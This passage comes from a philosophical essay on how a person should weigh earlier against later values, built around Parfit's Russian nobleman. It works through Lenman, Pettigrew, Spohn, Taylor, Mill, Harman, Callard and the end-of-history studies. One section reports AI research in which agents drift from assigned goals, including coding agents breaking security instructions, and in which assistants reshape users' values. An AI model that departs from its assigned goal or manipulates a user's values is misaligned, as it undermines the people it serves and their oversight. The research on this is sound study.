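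Derek might hesitate because abandoning his views would leave him with a divided life. Lenman finds this thought daft. A traveller who keeps changing direction makes slow progress, but one who is going the wrong way should turn round. Unity is only one of the things people care about, and Lenman doesn't claim it overrides the rest. It would have been better if Derek had been decent from the start. Since he wasn't, he will have to live with some shame about his youth, however well he behaves from now on.

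The veto is harder to deal with. Young Derek would find his older self's decency contemptible, so the older man's life isn't acceptable from all the standpoints he has held. Lenman replies that contractualists don't expect anyone to justify himself to people who object only because they are unreasonable. The older Derek can likewise dismiss his youthful standpoint as unreasonable.

This reply looks circular. Derek uses his present values to decide which of his past standpoints were reasonable, and then finds that every reasonable standpoint supports his present values. Lenman answers that this "can seem like circularity but is really just holism". Nobody can set aside all his values at once to judge them. He can only examine some by relying on others, like the sailors in the philosopher Otto Neurath's comparison, who have to rebuild their ship at sea because they can't bring it into dry dock.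 When Derek rejects racism, he might rely on his beliefs about cruelty and how to weigh evidence. He can examine those beliefs later by relying on others.

Lenman is right that Derek does nothing wrong by using the values he has. But someone who changed in the opposite direction, from a tolerant teenager to a neo-Nazi at forty, could use the same method. He too might examine parts of his outlook in the light of the rest, and dismiss his younger self as sentimental and unreasonable. Lenman could say that we can see from our own outlook that this man is mistaken. That seems correct, but then we are relying on our judgement about Nazism and not on any agreement between the man's earlier and later selves.

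Lenman doesn't call either of the Russian's outlooks unreasonable. He compares serious conflicts within a life to conflicts within a society. Every society has some crooks, whom the police can deal with. Similarly, most people have moments of weakness that they later disown and try to control. But a society is in much deeper trouble if its members disagree so completely that they can't share a political life. Lenman thinks the Russian's trouble is of this kind, because his outlooks differ irreconcilably over large parts of his adult life.

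If the young man considered the landowner unreasonable, he could ignore the landowner's objections and would not need to look for a life that suited them both. He would then just be following Parfit's rule. Lenman's contract is therefore most useful to someone who thinks his other self is wrong but not unreasonable. A young Russian who could say this of a cautious conservative might not be able to say it of the "corrupted" man he describes to his wife.

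### Scoring the choice at both ages

A rule that calculates can give an answer even when no choice suits both men. Suppose each of them scores the two options, with higher numbers for what he values more:

| | Give the land away | Keep the land |
|---|---|---|
| Young man's score | 10 | 0 |
| Older man's score | 2 | 8 |

If only the earlier values count, the Russian should give the land away. But it is unclear why he should go back to his values at twenty-five and no further. At fifteen he may have been devoted to the tsar and to his father's estates. By the same rule, Derek should have remained a neo-Nazi.

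If only the later values count, he should keep the land, unless he will repent at seventy, in which case perhaps he should give it away. The rule also has a stranger consequence: because the young man's choices partly determine what he will value later, he could satisfy it by arranging to approve of whatever he does. He might give away the land and then pay a hypnotist to make him love poverty, or keep it and have the hypnotist remove his guilt. Either would satisfy the rule, because it counts only his final approval and not how he comes to have it.

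In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew treats a person's past, present and future selves as a group whose attitudes the person has to combine whenever they make a choice. Each self gets a weight, and the weights add up to 1. To find the overall value of an option, the person multiplies the score each self gives it by that self's weight and adds the results. When the person is unsure what will happen, they also take the probabilities into account in the usual way.

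Let *w* be the weight of the young man's scores, so that the older man's scores have weight 1 − *w*. Giving the land away is then worth

10*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 8*w*,

and keeping it is worth

0*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 8*w*.

Giving scores higher than keeping when 2 + 8*w* is greater than 8 − 8*w*, or when *w* is greater than 0.375. At equal weights, giving scores 6 and keeping scores 4. The young man's preference prevails because he cares more about the choice. The options differ by ten points for him and by only six for the landowner.

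### Who sets the weights

Pettigrew thinks that rationality puts few strict limits on the weights, but he offers some reasons for choosing them. A past self may deserve weight because the present self benefits from its sacrifices. A self can have more weight if it shares more memories and beliefs with the present one. It can also have more weight if its values are similar, because a person who acts on values he finds alien is likely to feel alienated from what he is doing.

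None of these reasons gives either Russian much weight in the other's calculations. About twenty-five years separate them, and they disagree about what matters most to the young man. The landowner may owe something to his younger self for studying hard or looking after his health, but he inherited the estates, so he can't thank the young man for those.

Suppose the young man gives his own scores a weight of 0.7. Giving the land away comes to 7.6 and keeping it to 2.4, so he signs the document. If at fifty he gives his youthful scores a weight of only 0.2, giving comes to 3.6 and keeping to 6.4, so he asks his wife to revoke it. He has used the same rule and the same scores both times, but he is still in conflict with himself. The calculation would settle the matter only if the weights he chose at both ages were on the same side of 0.375, where the two options tie.

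He could try to avoid this by choosing weights that don't depend on when he does the calculation, such as counting every year of his adult life equally. Suppose his adult life runs from twenty to seventy and his scores change all at once. If his socialism lasts until he is thirty-five, it fills fifteen of the fifty years, so *w* is 0.3 and he should keep the land. If it lasts until he is forty, *w* is 0.4 and he should give it away. It would be odd if the peasants' claim to the land depended on those five years, or on whether a conservative landowner died at seventy or lived to ninety.

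Parfit would object to any scheme that required the young man to give equal weight to values he thinks worthless. Pettigrew's scheme allows unequal weights, but if the young man gives the landowner's values any weight, they could decide a close case. If he gives them none, he judges by his present values alone. The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs thinks he should do this, because a rational choice depends only on what a person believes and values when he makes it.

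### Comparing scores from different times

Even if the two men agreed on the weights, the sum would make sense only if a point meant the same to both of them. Suppose we double the landowner's scores, so that giving the land away gets 4 and keeping it gets 16. He would still make all the same choices and accept all the same gambles. An option that was halfway between the other two, at 5, would still be halfway between them, at 10. Doubling his scores changes only the unit in which we measure his preferences.

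But it does change the total. Giving the land away is now worth

10*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4 + 6*w*,

and keeping it is worth 16 − 16*w*. Giving wins only when *w* is greater than 12/22, or about 0.545. At equal weights, giving scores 7 and keeping scores 8, so the Russian should now keep the land. The answer has flipped although neither man has changed his mind about anything.

Adding the same number to both of the landowner's scores would have made no difference, because both totals would have risen equally. But the result does depend on the size of his unit. At equal weights, giving the land away has the higher total as long as we multiply his original scores by less than about 1.67. To choose the right multiplier, we would have to know how strongly he cares about the land compared with the young man, and we can't learn that from his preferences at fifty.

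Isaacs raised this problem for a related proposal by Pettigrew about deciding whether to have a child. Under that proposal, someone who doesn't know how much she would value being a parent could average the values that existing parents report. Isaacs objects that we can't average different people's scores without some further fact that connects their scales, such as that a certain score on one equals a certain score on another. The same difficulty arises for one person's earlier and later selves.

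One way to connect the scales is to give each man 1 for the option he prefers and 0 for the other. Then giving the land away wins when *w* is above 0.5, and equal weights produce a tie. But this assumes the land matters equally to both of them. A landowner who only slightly preferred to keep it would count as much as one who would be heartbroken to lose it.

We could instead compare the land with something else both men care about. Perhaps the young man would put up with ten days of toothache to make the gift, and the landowner with six days to prevent it. This gives us a common unit if a day of toothache is equally bad for both, but the landowner may have got used to toothache by fifty.

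The landowner has one advantage over someone comparing himself with a stranger, since he can remember being the young man. But people often remember that something hurt without remembering how the pain felt. He may remember weeping at the sight of the peasants' huts and still not know whether he cared about the peasants more than he now cares about his orchards. If he is embarrassed by his youthful socialism, he may also remember it as shallower than it was.

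A compromise can make the uncertainty matter less. Suppose the Russian could give away half the land, and that on their original scales the young man would score this 7 and the older man 6. At equal weights, the compromise scores 6.5, compared with 6 for giving everything and 4 for keeping everything. If we double the older man's scores, the compromise scores 9.5, compared with 7 for giving everything and 8 for keeping everything. It scores highest on either scale because each man thinks that half the land is considerably more than half as good as getting his way. If the young man thought a partial gift was almost worthless and the older man thought that breaking up the estates would ruin them, the compromise would do badly, and the choice of scale could again decide the result.

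### Spohn's missing information

Suppose the two men had a common scale. Spohn argues in *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail* that a sensible person would still need to know something the standard models leave out. Economists usually draw a tree of possible decisions to represent a person who expects his preferences to change. Each point where he has to choose has its own options, probabilities and scores, which can differ in any way from those at other points. They then apply a rule to the whole tree to determine what he should do at the start.

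The usual rule is *sophisticated choice*. It starts at the end of the decision tree, works out what the person will do there, and then works backwards, finding his best choice at each earlier point given what he will do later. A young Russian who follows it will expect the landowner to keep any land he still controls, so he will try to put the land beyond the landowner's reach. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended an alternative called *resolute choice*, in which a person settles on a plan at the start and carries it out even if he later prefers something else. A resolute Russian would decide at twenty-five to hand over the estates and then do so. The man in Parfit's story evidently doesn't trust himself to do this.

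Spohn thinks that each rule is reasonable in some cases, but that nothing in the tree shows which rule fits which case. To support this, he tells pairs of stories with the same tree but different sensible choices. In one story, he reads a beautiful travel brochure late in the evening and longs to book a €3,000 trip. He can resolve to go straight to the agency in the morning, or he can sleep on it and see whether he still wants to go. In the other story, he is about to walk down a street full of hawkers selling ornate goods that he thinks aren't worth even €5. He can resolve to ignore them, or he can listen and risk letting them talk him into buying something.

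In both stories he now prefers one option, scoring it 1 and the other 0, and he can either protect this preference or expose it to a fifty per cent chance of reversing. The formal descriptions are identical, yet many people would sleep on the expensive trip, because they distrust the excitement the brochure produced, and would close their ears to the hawkers, because they distrust the effect of the sales talk. Spohn claims only that a person could reasonably treat the two cases differently, and that a rule based on the tree alone can't allow for this.

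Spohn's other pair of stories concerns changes in belief. A patient has a fifty per cent chance of having a disease and can take a cheap test before deciding on treatment. A traveller knows that his train leaves at either eight or eleven, and can write down both times or risk forgetting one overnight. Spohn assigns the same scores in both cases: 2 for treating the disease or catching the early train, 2 for correctly skipping treatment or setting off late for the late train, −2 for unnecessary treatment or a three-hour wait, and −10 for leaving the disease untreated or missing the train. The test has a fifty per cent chance of giving a definite answer, and the traveller has a fifty per cent chance of forgetting one of the times. Clearly the patient should take the test and the traveller should write down the times.

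This pair is less convincing, because a complete tree can distinguish the two cases. Without the test, the patient should have the treatment, which has an expected score of 0. The test raises this to 1, because any definite answer it gives is correct. The traveller who writes down both times and leaves early also has an expected score of 0. If he doesn't write them down, he has a 25 per cent chance of remembering only the later time and setting off late, which has an expected score of −4. This lowers his overall expected score to −1. The cases differ because the test result depends on whether the patient is ill, whereas what the traveller forgets doesn't depend on when the train leaves. Spohn concedes that a more detailed model might separate his pairs, but expects that someone could then construct new pairs to defeat it.

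The brochure and the hawkers are harder to separate in this way, because no fact about the world makes the later preference correct. Spohn suggests that the models leave out whether a change puts the person in a *superior* or an *inferior* position to decide. Learning something usually improves his position, while forgetting, emotional turmoil and seduction usually make it worse. But Spohn doesn't think there is always an objective answer. One person may trust himself only when calm, while another may have learned to trust his rare moments of excitement over his boring sobriety.

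The scores in the Russian's table would fit either a landowner who changed his mind about land reform after watching small farms fail for twenty years, or one who had merely grown used to living comfortably. Most people would want to give the first man's scores more weight, and Pettigrew's scheme allows this. But both men would have the same scores, so whoever chooses the weights has to find out in some other way why the Russian's values changed.

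### Choosing a rule for AI systems

Some AI researchers have to choose a rule of this kind, because an assistant that serves a person's values may also change them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food and then asks it to order fast food. They compare eight rules and find a flaw in each. An assistant that serves only her initial values may stop her from changing her mind even when she has good reasons to. If it serves only her final values, it is free to change them, perhaps by soothing her health worries until she is happy with fast food.

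Carroll and colleagues also propose a rule that lets an assistant act only if every set of values the person might come to have ranks the result at least as high as doing nothing. Like Lenman's contract, this rule gives each standpoint a veto, and it often permits only inaction. They also point out, much as Spohn does, that an assistant that turns a man into a conspiracy theorist can have exactly the same mathematical description as one that nudges a tired woman into exercising, though many people would object only to the first.

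*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) applies Pettigrew's idea to assistants that learn only from a user's past preferences and so in effect give her future selves no weight.

Researchers who study AI agents, which carry out tasks on someone's behalf, often judge them by their first instruction. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, told language models to manage a simulated share portfolio for one goal, such as cutting emissions, and then exposed them to messages favouring another, such as profit. They called departures from the original goal "goal drift", and found some in all four models they tested. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found that most newer models resisted this pressure, but often drifted when they took over from a weaker model that had already drifted. When the researchers replaced the original instruction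 partway through, two models kept pursuing the old goal, which now counted as a failure.

Drift isn't always for the worse. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, found that coding agents were generally more likely to break instructions that went against security or privacy than instructions that protected them, though one model drifted away from privacy.

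*HorizonBench* (2026), which tests how well assistants keep up with a user's changing preferences, takes the latest preferences as the standard and uses the earlier ones as distractors. This makes sense because a user may revise her own preferences, whereas an agent's goal belongs to whoever assigned it. The young Russian treats his older self as an agent bound by his instructions, while his older self thinks he is only revising his own preferences.

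## What would show betrayal, corruption or growth

Anyone who wants to give the Russian's two outlooks different weights has to find out whether he got better or worse between twenty-five and fifty. The young man has already called the change corruption, and the older landowner would probably call it growth. His wife is thinking about betrayal, which is a separate question, so she could be right whether the change was corruption or growth.

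### Broken faith and changed values

Whether the Russian has betrayed anyone depends on what he promised, to whom, and whether that person released him. In Parfit's story he promises the land to nobody, so suppose that at twenty-five he also gave the peasants his word that they would have it. His life could then go in any of these ways:

| | He keeps his word to the peasants | He breaks his word to the peasants |
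|---|---|---|
| His values or judgement improve | He learns why small farms fail, and hands over the land with a fund for bad harvests | He learns why small farms fail, rightly concludes that the gift would ruin the peasants, and keeps the land without consulting them |
| His values or judgement get worse | He comes to despise the peasants but hands over the land because he fears a scandal | He comes to despise the peasants and keeps the land for the rents |
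| His values merely change | He loses interest in politics and takes up astronomy, but hands over the land | He loses interest in politics and keeps the land to pay for an observatory |

The man who keeps the land for the peasants' own good has grown wiser, but he has still broken faith with them, because they could have released him from his promise and he never asked. If he had explained the danger and they had agreed, he would have kept faith with them while holding the same values.

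The rows and columns aren't entirely independent, since caring about one's word is itself a value. A man who would break a promise so that he could buy a telescope may have become worse in that respect, however harmless his new hobby is. Of the signs that might distinguish growth from corruption, clouded judgement bears most directly on the wife's question about betrayal, because her husband can release her from her promise only if he is of sound mind.

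### Judgement clouded by drink, illness or pressure

Suppose the landowner asks for his estates back while he is drinking heavily, feverish, or being threatened by a creditor. We would want to know what state he was in when he changed his mind and, more importantly, whether he still holds the new view once that state has passed. A socialist and a conservative could agree to check by waiting until he is sober, for example, and asking him again.

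Parfit rules this explanation out for the older man but not for the younger one, who might have signed the document at three in the morning after a speech by a friend he badly wanted to impress. The older man has a fair complaint if his younger self would have torn it up a week later, but the late night doesn't matter if he would have signed it again every month for ten years.

The check works less well for lasting states of mind, such as a fear of poverty. It also works only where people agree about what clouds judgement. Everyone accepts that brandy does, but the landowner may say that pity clouded his judgement at twenty-five, just after a child's funeral in the village, while a socialist may say that he never saw more clearly than he did then. Whether his pity was a distortion depends on how much the peasants' suffering ought to count, which is part of what the two men disagree about.

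### Ideals that fade when the inheritance arrives

A sober man can still have a bad reason for changing his mind. If the Russian remained a socialist until the week he took possession of the estates, even a conservative who welcomed his new opinions might wonder about his reasons. It would help to know whether he would have changed his mind if the land had gone to a cousin, and whether he now defends all landowners or only himself.

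We could also ask whether he had any reasons for changing his values. Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, draws a distinction like Korsgaard's between changes people make in themselves and changes they merely undergo. Following Joseph Raz, Callard counts a change as a person's own work if she makes it because she thinks she sees a reason for it. A landowner who can't say why he stopped being a socialist resembles someone who exercises a little less every day without noticing.

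But a man who has just come into a fortune will easily find reasons to keep it. If he reads only pamphlets in defence of landlords, he will soon be able to explain his new views at length. So we need to know whether he changed his views because of those reasons, and whether he would have given up the new ones if the reasons had turned out to be bad.

A person can also knowingly accept a change for the worse. Callard mentions someone who takes a job although she can see it will make her jaded and cynical, because she thinks the good she can do outweighs the harm to her. The Russian might likewise take charge of the estates to protect the peasants from a brutal steward, expecting the work to harden him. If he became cynical, that would still be a change for the worse, even though it resulted from a decent choice.

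Even a suspicious cause can have a good effect. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) gives the example of war, which may leave some people much kinder and others much more callous. One heir might open the estate's accounts, see for the first time how little the peasants keep, and become more generous than he was as a student. Another might see the same figures and want to spend the income on a new carriage. The timing of a change is a reason to investigate it, but doesn't show whether the change was for the better.

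People of any politics can agree that a man is a poor judge of what he stands to gain from. They may disagree about how else the inheritance affected the Russian. A conservative could say that only an owner learns what land means to a family, so the Russian's views naturally changed when he became one, just as people's views of parenthood change when they have children. The young man wasn't disinterested either. His friends admired him for the gift, and he wouldn't have to give anything up for several years.

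### The verdict of someone who has lived both ways

If owning land teaches people something, perhaps we should consult those who have tried both ways of life. The philosopher John Stuart Mill ranks pleasures this way in *A Pig, a Fool, and Socrates*, an extract from his *Utilitarianism* (1863). One pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all of those who have experienced both decidedly prefer it, and not because they feel morally obliged to. If they disagree, the majority decides. Mill thinks these "competent judges" prefer a life that uses their higher faculties, even when it brings more discontent. He says it is better to be "Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied", and that the fool disagrees because he knows only his own side of the question.

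The landowner has been a young socialist and a middle-aged landlord, but he has never been a man of fifty who had given his estates away. To learn about that life, we would have to ask other heirs, including some who gave up their land decades ago.

Mill also discusses people very like the nobleman, who begin with "youthful enthusiasm for everything noble" and later sink into indolence and selfishness. He denies that they are counterexamples. They have known the higher pleasures, but he thinks they never chose the lower ones over them. He says the capacity for nobler feelings is a tender plant, which in most young people soon dies if their work and company give it no exercise. By the time they devote themselves entirely to lower pleasures, they can no longer enjoy the higher ones, so they are no longer competent to compare the two.

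On this account the landowner might not be a competent judge after all. But we can't disqualify him merely because he prefers his estates, or nobody could testify against the nobler life. We would need separate evidence that he had lost the capacity, such as his wife noticing that he no longer feels anything when an old friend makes a sacrifice he would once have admired. He might still be able to explain what he believed and why, which was Franklin-Hall's test for whether Mr Amato had revised his values, but that wouldn't show he had kept the capacity, because a man can accurately describe an enthusiasm he is no longer able to feel.

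Mill's method has a more basic limitation, because he uses it to decide which way of life is more enjoyable, apart from its moral attributes and consequences. If every heir who had tried both lives preferred to keep his land, this would show that owning land is pleasant, but not that the peasants had no claim to it.

The philosopher Charles Taylor thinks that mere preferences are the wrong kind of evidence for moral conclusions. In *Explanation and Practical Reason*, he points out that someone hopelessly addicted to smoking can't help wanting to smoke, but this doesn't show that he ought to. Some aims are worth pursuing only while a person wants them, such as Taylor's plan to have a strawberry ice cream after lunch. Others are what he calls *strong evaluations*, and someone who stopped caring about them would show himself to be insensitive, brutish or morally perverse.

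The young Russian holds his socialism in this way, which is why he can call his later self corrupted before he knows anything else about that self. But the landowner he becomes may have strong evaluations of his own. If he thinks that a decent man preserves what his family built, he will see the young man's readiness to give it away as a kind of callousness.

### Steps that remove an error

Taylor argues that we can sometimes judge between outlooks in another way, by showing that moving from one to the other would be a gain in understanding, while moving back would be a loss. This matters in deep disagreements, where there may be no standard that both sides accept and that clearly favours one of them. People often assume that they need such a standard to settle a dispute.

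He takes an example from Alasdair MacIntyre's account of the history of physics. Followers of Aristotle believed that nothing moves without a mover, so they looked in vain for something that kept pushing a cannonball after it left the cannon. Galileo and his successors stopped treating continued motion as something that needs a cause. Their theories explained the motion better and also explained why the Aristotelians had got stuck. The Aristotelians had no comparable explanation of Galileo's success.

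Sometimes we can recognise the step itself as an improvement. Taylor imagines walking into a classroom and seeming to see something very odd. He shakes his head, rubs his eyes, looks again, and sees a pink elephant with yellow polka dots. There probably isn't an elephant there, but he trusts the second look more than the first because he has done what normally corrects a mistake.

His moral example is a boy called Pete, who screams at his parents, is arrogant towards his younger siblings and constantly feels cheated. Pete has been assuming, without quite realising it, that his family owes him more because he is the eldest. When he notices this assumption, he can't accept it, and he begins to behave better. He is confident that he has grown, because his old attitude depended on a belief he could hold only while he didn't look at it clearly.

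The landowner could defend part of his change by pointing to what he has learned. Suppose that at twenty-five he believed peasants would prosper on small plots, and that he has since watched such plots fail in three neighbouring villages. If he returned to his old belief only by forgetting what he saw, he couldn't call that progress. A socialist can admit that the landowner has grown in this respect. But he has learned only about small plots, and this might lead him to give the peasants the land in common, or to give them money as well. If he concludes that he should keep everything, he must have some further reason.

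The nobleman might say that his socialism was really anger with his father, and that it faded once he understood this. If his socialism had no other support, his case would resemble Pete's. But if he also believed that those who work the land should own it, discovering his anger would not refute that belief.

Someone who supports the gift can use Taylor's approach too. According to Taylor, people who defend terrible policies usually accept ordinary morality but plead for an exception, which is often easy to attack. Opponents of equal status for women, for example, had to argue that women were human beings but too weak or ill-equipped for men's roles, and many of these claims failed when women could try them. Suppose the landowner agrees that nobody should go hungry beside a full granary, but says that his peasants would only drink away their profits. His wife could suggest letting ten families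 farm for themselves for five years. If they did well and he found a new excuse, she would have reason to think that the excuses weren't what had changed his mind.

How much this method assumes depends on the kind of error. A person of any politics can recognise a contradiction or a false belief about harvests. But Taylor also counts it as a gain when someone notices a relevant factor he had been ignoring, and here the two Russians will disagree again, because each can claim that his own view includes what the other left out. The landowner says he used to ignore his duty to his ancestors, and the young man would say the landowner is now ignoring hunger.

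A person may also learn to call an old opinion confusion because others have worn him down. Pete ends up describing himself as his parents described him to a social worker. He may be right, but a boy with a real grievance might have ended up saying the same thing.

When a step removes an error, Taylor claims only that the new view is better than the old one, so a third view might be better than both. He accepts that reason may be unable to settle some disputes between people from very different cultures. The Russian should find it easier to settle the dispute between his younger and older views, since he had the same upbringing at both ages and can remember what convinced him before.

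### Being glad afterwards

A seemingly simpler test is to ask the Russian, late in life, whether he is glad of what he did. People often make decisions by predicting whether they will be glad of them. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) describes choosing between working on a paper and going to a film. She realised that if she worked, she would be glad the next day, and concluded that she should work. She thinks this was good reasoning because the fact that things would go better if she worked explains both why she would be glad and why she should work.

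The reasoning fails in other cases. A fourteen-year-old girl is considering having a baby. If she has one, she will love the child and won't wish she had waited. It doesn't follow that she should have a baby now.

Harman denies that love will distort the girl's judgement. A mother can recognise that things would have been better overall if she had waited to conceive, and still reasonably prefer that her child exists. The girl doesn't yet have a child to love, so she doesn't have this reason for preferring to conceive. Becoming a mother changes what it is reasonable for her to want, even though nobody has misled her.

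Harman therefore rejects a principle she calls *Reflection for Desires*. It says that if a person reasonably expects to have a reasonable preference later, when she will be in at least as good a position to judge, she should have that preference now. Harman thinks van Fraassen's parallel principle for beliefs may be true even though the one for desires is false, because beliefs are always supposed to match the truth, whereas the people we love change, and so does what we may reasonably want for their sake.

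Harman argues similarly about parents deciding whether to give a deaf baby a cochlear implant. If they refuse it, they may later be reasonably glad that their grown child is who he is, but their gladness wouldn't show that they should have refused. She also believes they should prefer the implant. She acknowledges this is controversial, and her objection to the principle doesn't depend on that belief.

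The Russian could easily be in the mother's position. Suppose that at sixty he is glad he got the estates back, because his daughters grew up there and he can't wish he had never had the house without wishing they were different women. This is a reasonable thing for a father to feel, but it isn't evidence about who should have had the land. It would be better evidence if he were glad because the villages had done well.

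Harman thinks several things can make later gladness poor evidence, including love for particular people, misleading information, and an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. After thirty years as a landlord, the Russian may find it as hard to imagine being a man who gave everything away as he once found it to imagine being a landlord.

He might also have been glad either way. The girl who waits will probably have a different child in her twenties, love that child, and be glad she waited. This problem is common with what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls *transformative experiences*. Such an experience teaches someone something she could learn only by having it, just as nobody can learn the taste of durian from a description (an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). It also changes her core preferences or goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of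 Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of falling in love. Inheriting vast estates might have both effects on the Russian.

Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, discuss what this means for lawyers and policymakers who want to let people judge whether a choice has made them better off. For transformative choices, this standard may not favour any one option, because people might be happy with whichever they chose. Paul and Sunstein think that welfare may settle the matter, though there are serious doubts about whether we can compare the goods involved. In the Russian's case, we would have to consider the peasants' welfare as well as his.

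We also can't just ask which choice would make the nobleman gladder. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and is barely making ends meet. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. Mary shouldn't have the child, even though she would be intensely glad of it if she did, and would feel only a mild satisfaction at having been prudent if she didn't.

It would be more impressive if the Russian would be glad to have given the land away but would regret having kept it. Harman's cases don't refute the rule that someone should choose an option if they would reasonably be glad to have chosen it and would reasonably regret not choosing it. She leaves open whether the rule has exceptions.

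### Working towards a value one doesn't yet grasp

Later approval might count for more if the person had been trying to reach the outlook from which he now approves. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of *Aspiration*, Callard (2018) discusses people who want to appreciate classical music but don't yet enjoy it. Such a person may pinch herself to stay awake at a concert because she has an inkling that the music is worth hearing and is working to understand why. Callard calls this *aspiration*, and calls the aspirant's reasons *proleptic*, meaning that she acts for the sake of a value she will fully understand only later.

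Aspiration differs from changing oneself to serve values one already has. On a visit to relatives in Hungary, Callard stopped being a vegetarian because she already valued being a good guest. When she began graduate study in classics, by contrast, she could have said only vaguely that she wanted a fulfilling life. She found out what she was looking for by translating thousands of pages of Greek and Latin.

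In Callard's view, an aspirant's later self sets the standard for her earlier self. The music student regards herself as an imperfect version of the listener she hopes to become. An earlier self sometimes has authority over a later one because it is in a better position to judge, as when a smoker resolves to quit before the craving returns. But someone starting to acquire a new value is not in a better position to judge than her later self. Coming first doesn't give her authority either, since she too had earlier selves.

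This doesn't mean the landowner has authority over the young man, who was never trying to become him. If the young man's ideals simply faded, he wasn't trying to learn anything. We might think differently if at thirty he had begun to suspect that his socialist friends were missing something about looking after land, and had apprenticed himself to an old forester to find out what it was. He would then have worked to reach his later outlook.

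Even so, he might have worked his way into a mistake. A recruit to a sect can also pinch himself to stay awake during the sermons, rely on his teachers, and say years later that he finally understands. On Callard's account, this isn't aspiration if the sect has nothing of value to teach. In *Self-Creation and Responsibility*, the next chapter of *Aspiration*, she argues that nobody can learn a value that isn't there, so if a gangster's life has no value, a person can set out to become a gangster but can't aspire to it. We can therefore call the landowner's change aspiration only if we already think he had something worth learning. In her essay on liberal education, Callard likewise acknowledges that some changes are for the worse and assumes that the ones she discusses are for the better. She explains how growth can be a person's own achievement, but we need some other way to tell whether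 the person has grown.

### Which man readers side with when the politics change

In the reversed case, a young conservative makes his wife promise never to let him give the land to the peasants, and after living through a famine he asks her to let him do so. If a reader who sided with the young socialist now sides with the older reformer, she can't be relying on a general rule that earlier ideals take priority, or that later ones do. She probably thinks the peasants should have the land, and so she calls the man who agrees with her the better one.

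However, the two stories differ in more than their politics. The socialist becomes richer by changing his mind, while the conservative gives up his estates. The conservative has also seen a famine, and Parfit's story gives the socialist no comparable evidence. The reader might distrust the socialist's change because he profits from it, and trust the conservative's because it comes from seeing how people live.

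We can find out by changing these details. Suppose the older reformer has gambling debts, has never visited the villages, and lives under a government that offers twice the market price for any land that goes to peasants. Suppose the older conservative's estates lose money every year and he has a good offer for them, but he has decided, after long study and against his own interest, that he ought to keep them. If the reader still says that the reformer has grown and the conservative has been corrupted, her judgment must rest mostly on her view of what should happen to the land. If she reverses her verdicts, she was judging how each man came to change his mind.

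She can let her view of the land decide the matter, since nobody can recognise growth without some idea of what is better. But she should then be ready to defend that view. Praising the young socialist's sincerity or the older reformer's experience doesn't defend it, since she wasn't impressed by the same qualities in the young conservative and the older landowner.

The reader's answer about betrayal shouldn't change so easily, since Parfit's argument about the promise applies equally to both wives. She could reply that a promise to help keep land from hungry people was never binding, because nobody can bind herself to do wrong. But then she is again relying on her view of the land to decide what a promise can require.

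### What someone who denies objective values can still say

People who think that no values are objectively better than others can still say much of what others say about the Russian. They can establish what he promised and whether anyone released him from it. They can point out that he was drunk, that he is wrong about the harvests, or that he demands sacrifices from his neighbours that he won't make himself. They can also criticise him for failing to meet standards he still accepts.

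They can also object to some combinations of desires. Harman observes that even if reason neither requires nor forbids any particular desire, a person's overall preferences should be consistent. She shouldn't want, all things considered, both to finish her paper tonight and to watch a film that would prevent it. Similarly, a landowner shouldn't want, all things considered, both for no child in his villages to go hungry and to collect rents he knows will leave some hungry.

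But suppose both Russians are sober, well informed and consistent, and still disagree. Someone who denies objective values can say that the landowner is worse by her own values, and can oppose him with complete conviction, but she can't say that he no longer recognizes something that is true whatever anyone thinks of it. The young man seems to mean this when he calls his later self corrupted, and the landowner seems to mean something similar when he says he has learned better.

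Someone who denies objective values also has a harder time accounting for growth like the music student's. In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard argues that a person can have reasons she couldn't reach by reasoning soundly from what she already wants. Someone learning to value music isn't satisfying values she already has. If growth means living up more fully to one's existing values, the student has changed without growing. If it means coming to approve of oneself by one's new values, the student has grown, but so has the recruit to the sect. Someone who denies objective values can prefer the student and say why, but her reasons will come from her own values.

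Taylor doubts that people can think about their lives in this way. Most of his beginning students say that morality is subjective, but he suspects that this reflects what they consider intellectually respectable more than what they deeply believe. He argues that people deciding what to do can't avoid treating some aims as worth having whether or not they want them. A sceptic could answer that people may be mistaken even if they can't help thinking this way. The young Russian thinks this way when he asks for his wife's promise. If he told her that he merely happened to value socialism, he could still ask her to take his side, but the landowner could later ask her to take the landowner's side for the same reason.

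## How people predict and judge changes of values

When the young Russian signs the document, he predicts that his ideals may not last. Many years later, his wife has to judge whether the man asking for the land is still the man she married. Psychologists have studied how people make such predictions and judgements, and one experiment used Parfit's story.

### Expecting to stay the same

Most people seem to expect less change in themselves than the young Russian does. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) surveyed more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68. For their study of values, 2,717 people recruited through a television show's website rated the personal importance of ten basic values, such as security, success and hedonism. Some then rated the values as they thought they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to ten years later.

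Quoidbach and colleagues compared how much each age group expected to change over the next decade with how much people ten years older remembered changing over the last one. For example, they compared 25-year-olds' predictions with 35-year-olds' memories. Young, middle-aged and older people all expected less change than people ten years older remembered. The regression coefficient for predicting rather than remembering was −0.46 overall and −0.34 among people aged fifty and over, so the gap was smaller among older people but still present. The researchers think people see the present as the moment when they have finally become who they will always be.

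People may exaggerate how much they have changed. To check this for personality, Quoidbach and colleagues used a long-running American survey that had tested 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. On a scale where 1 means no change, the survey's participants scored 0.52. The researchers' own participants scored 0.51 when they remembered the past and 0.65 when they predicted the future, which suggests that the memories were about right and the predictions underestimated change. But the two groups were different people who had filled in different questionnaires, and the researchers did not check this for values. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, wrote that the effect would be easier to believe with data on actual change instead of memories.

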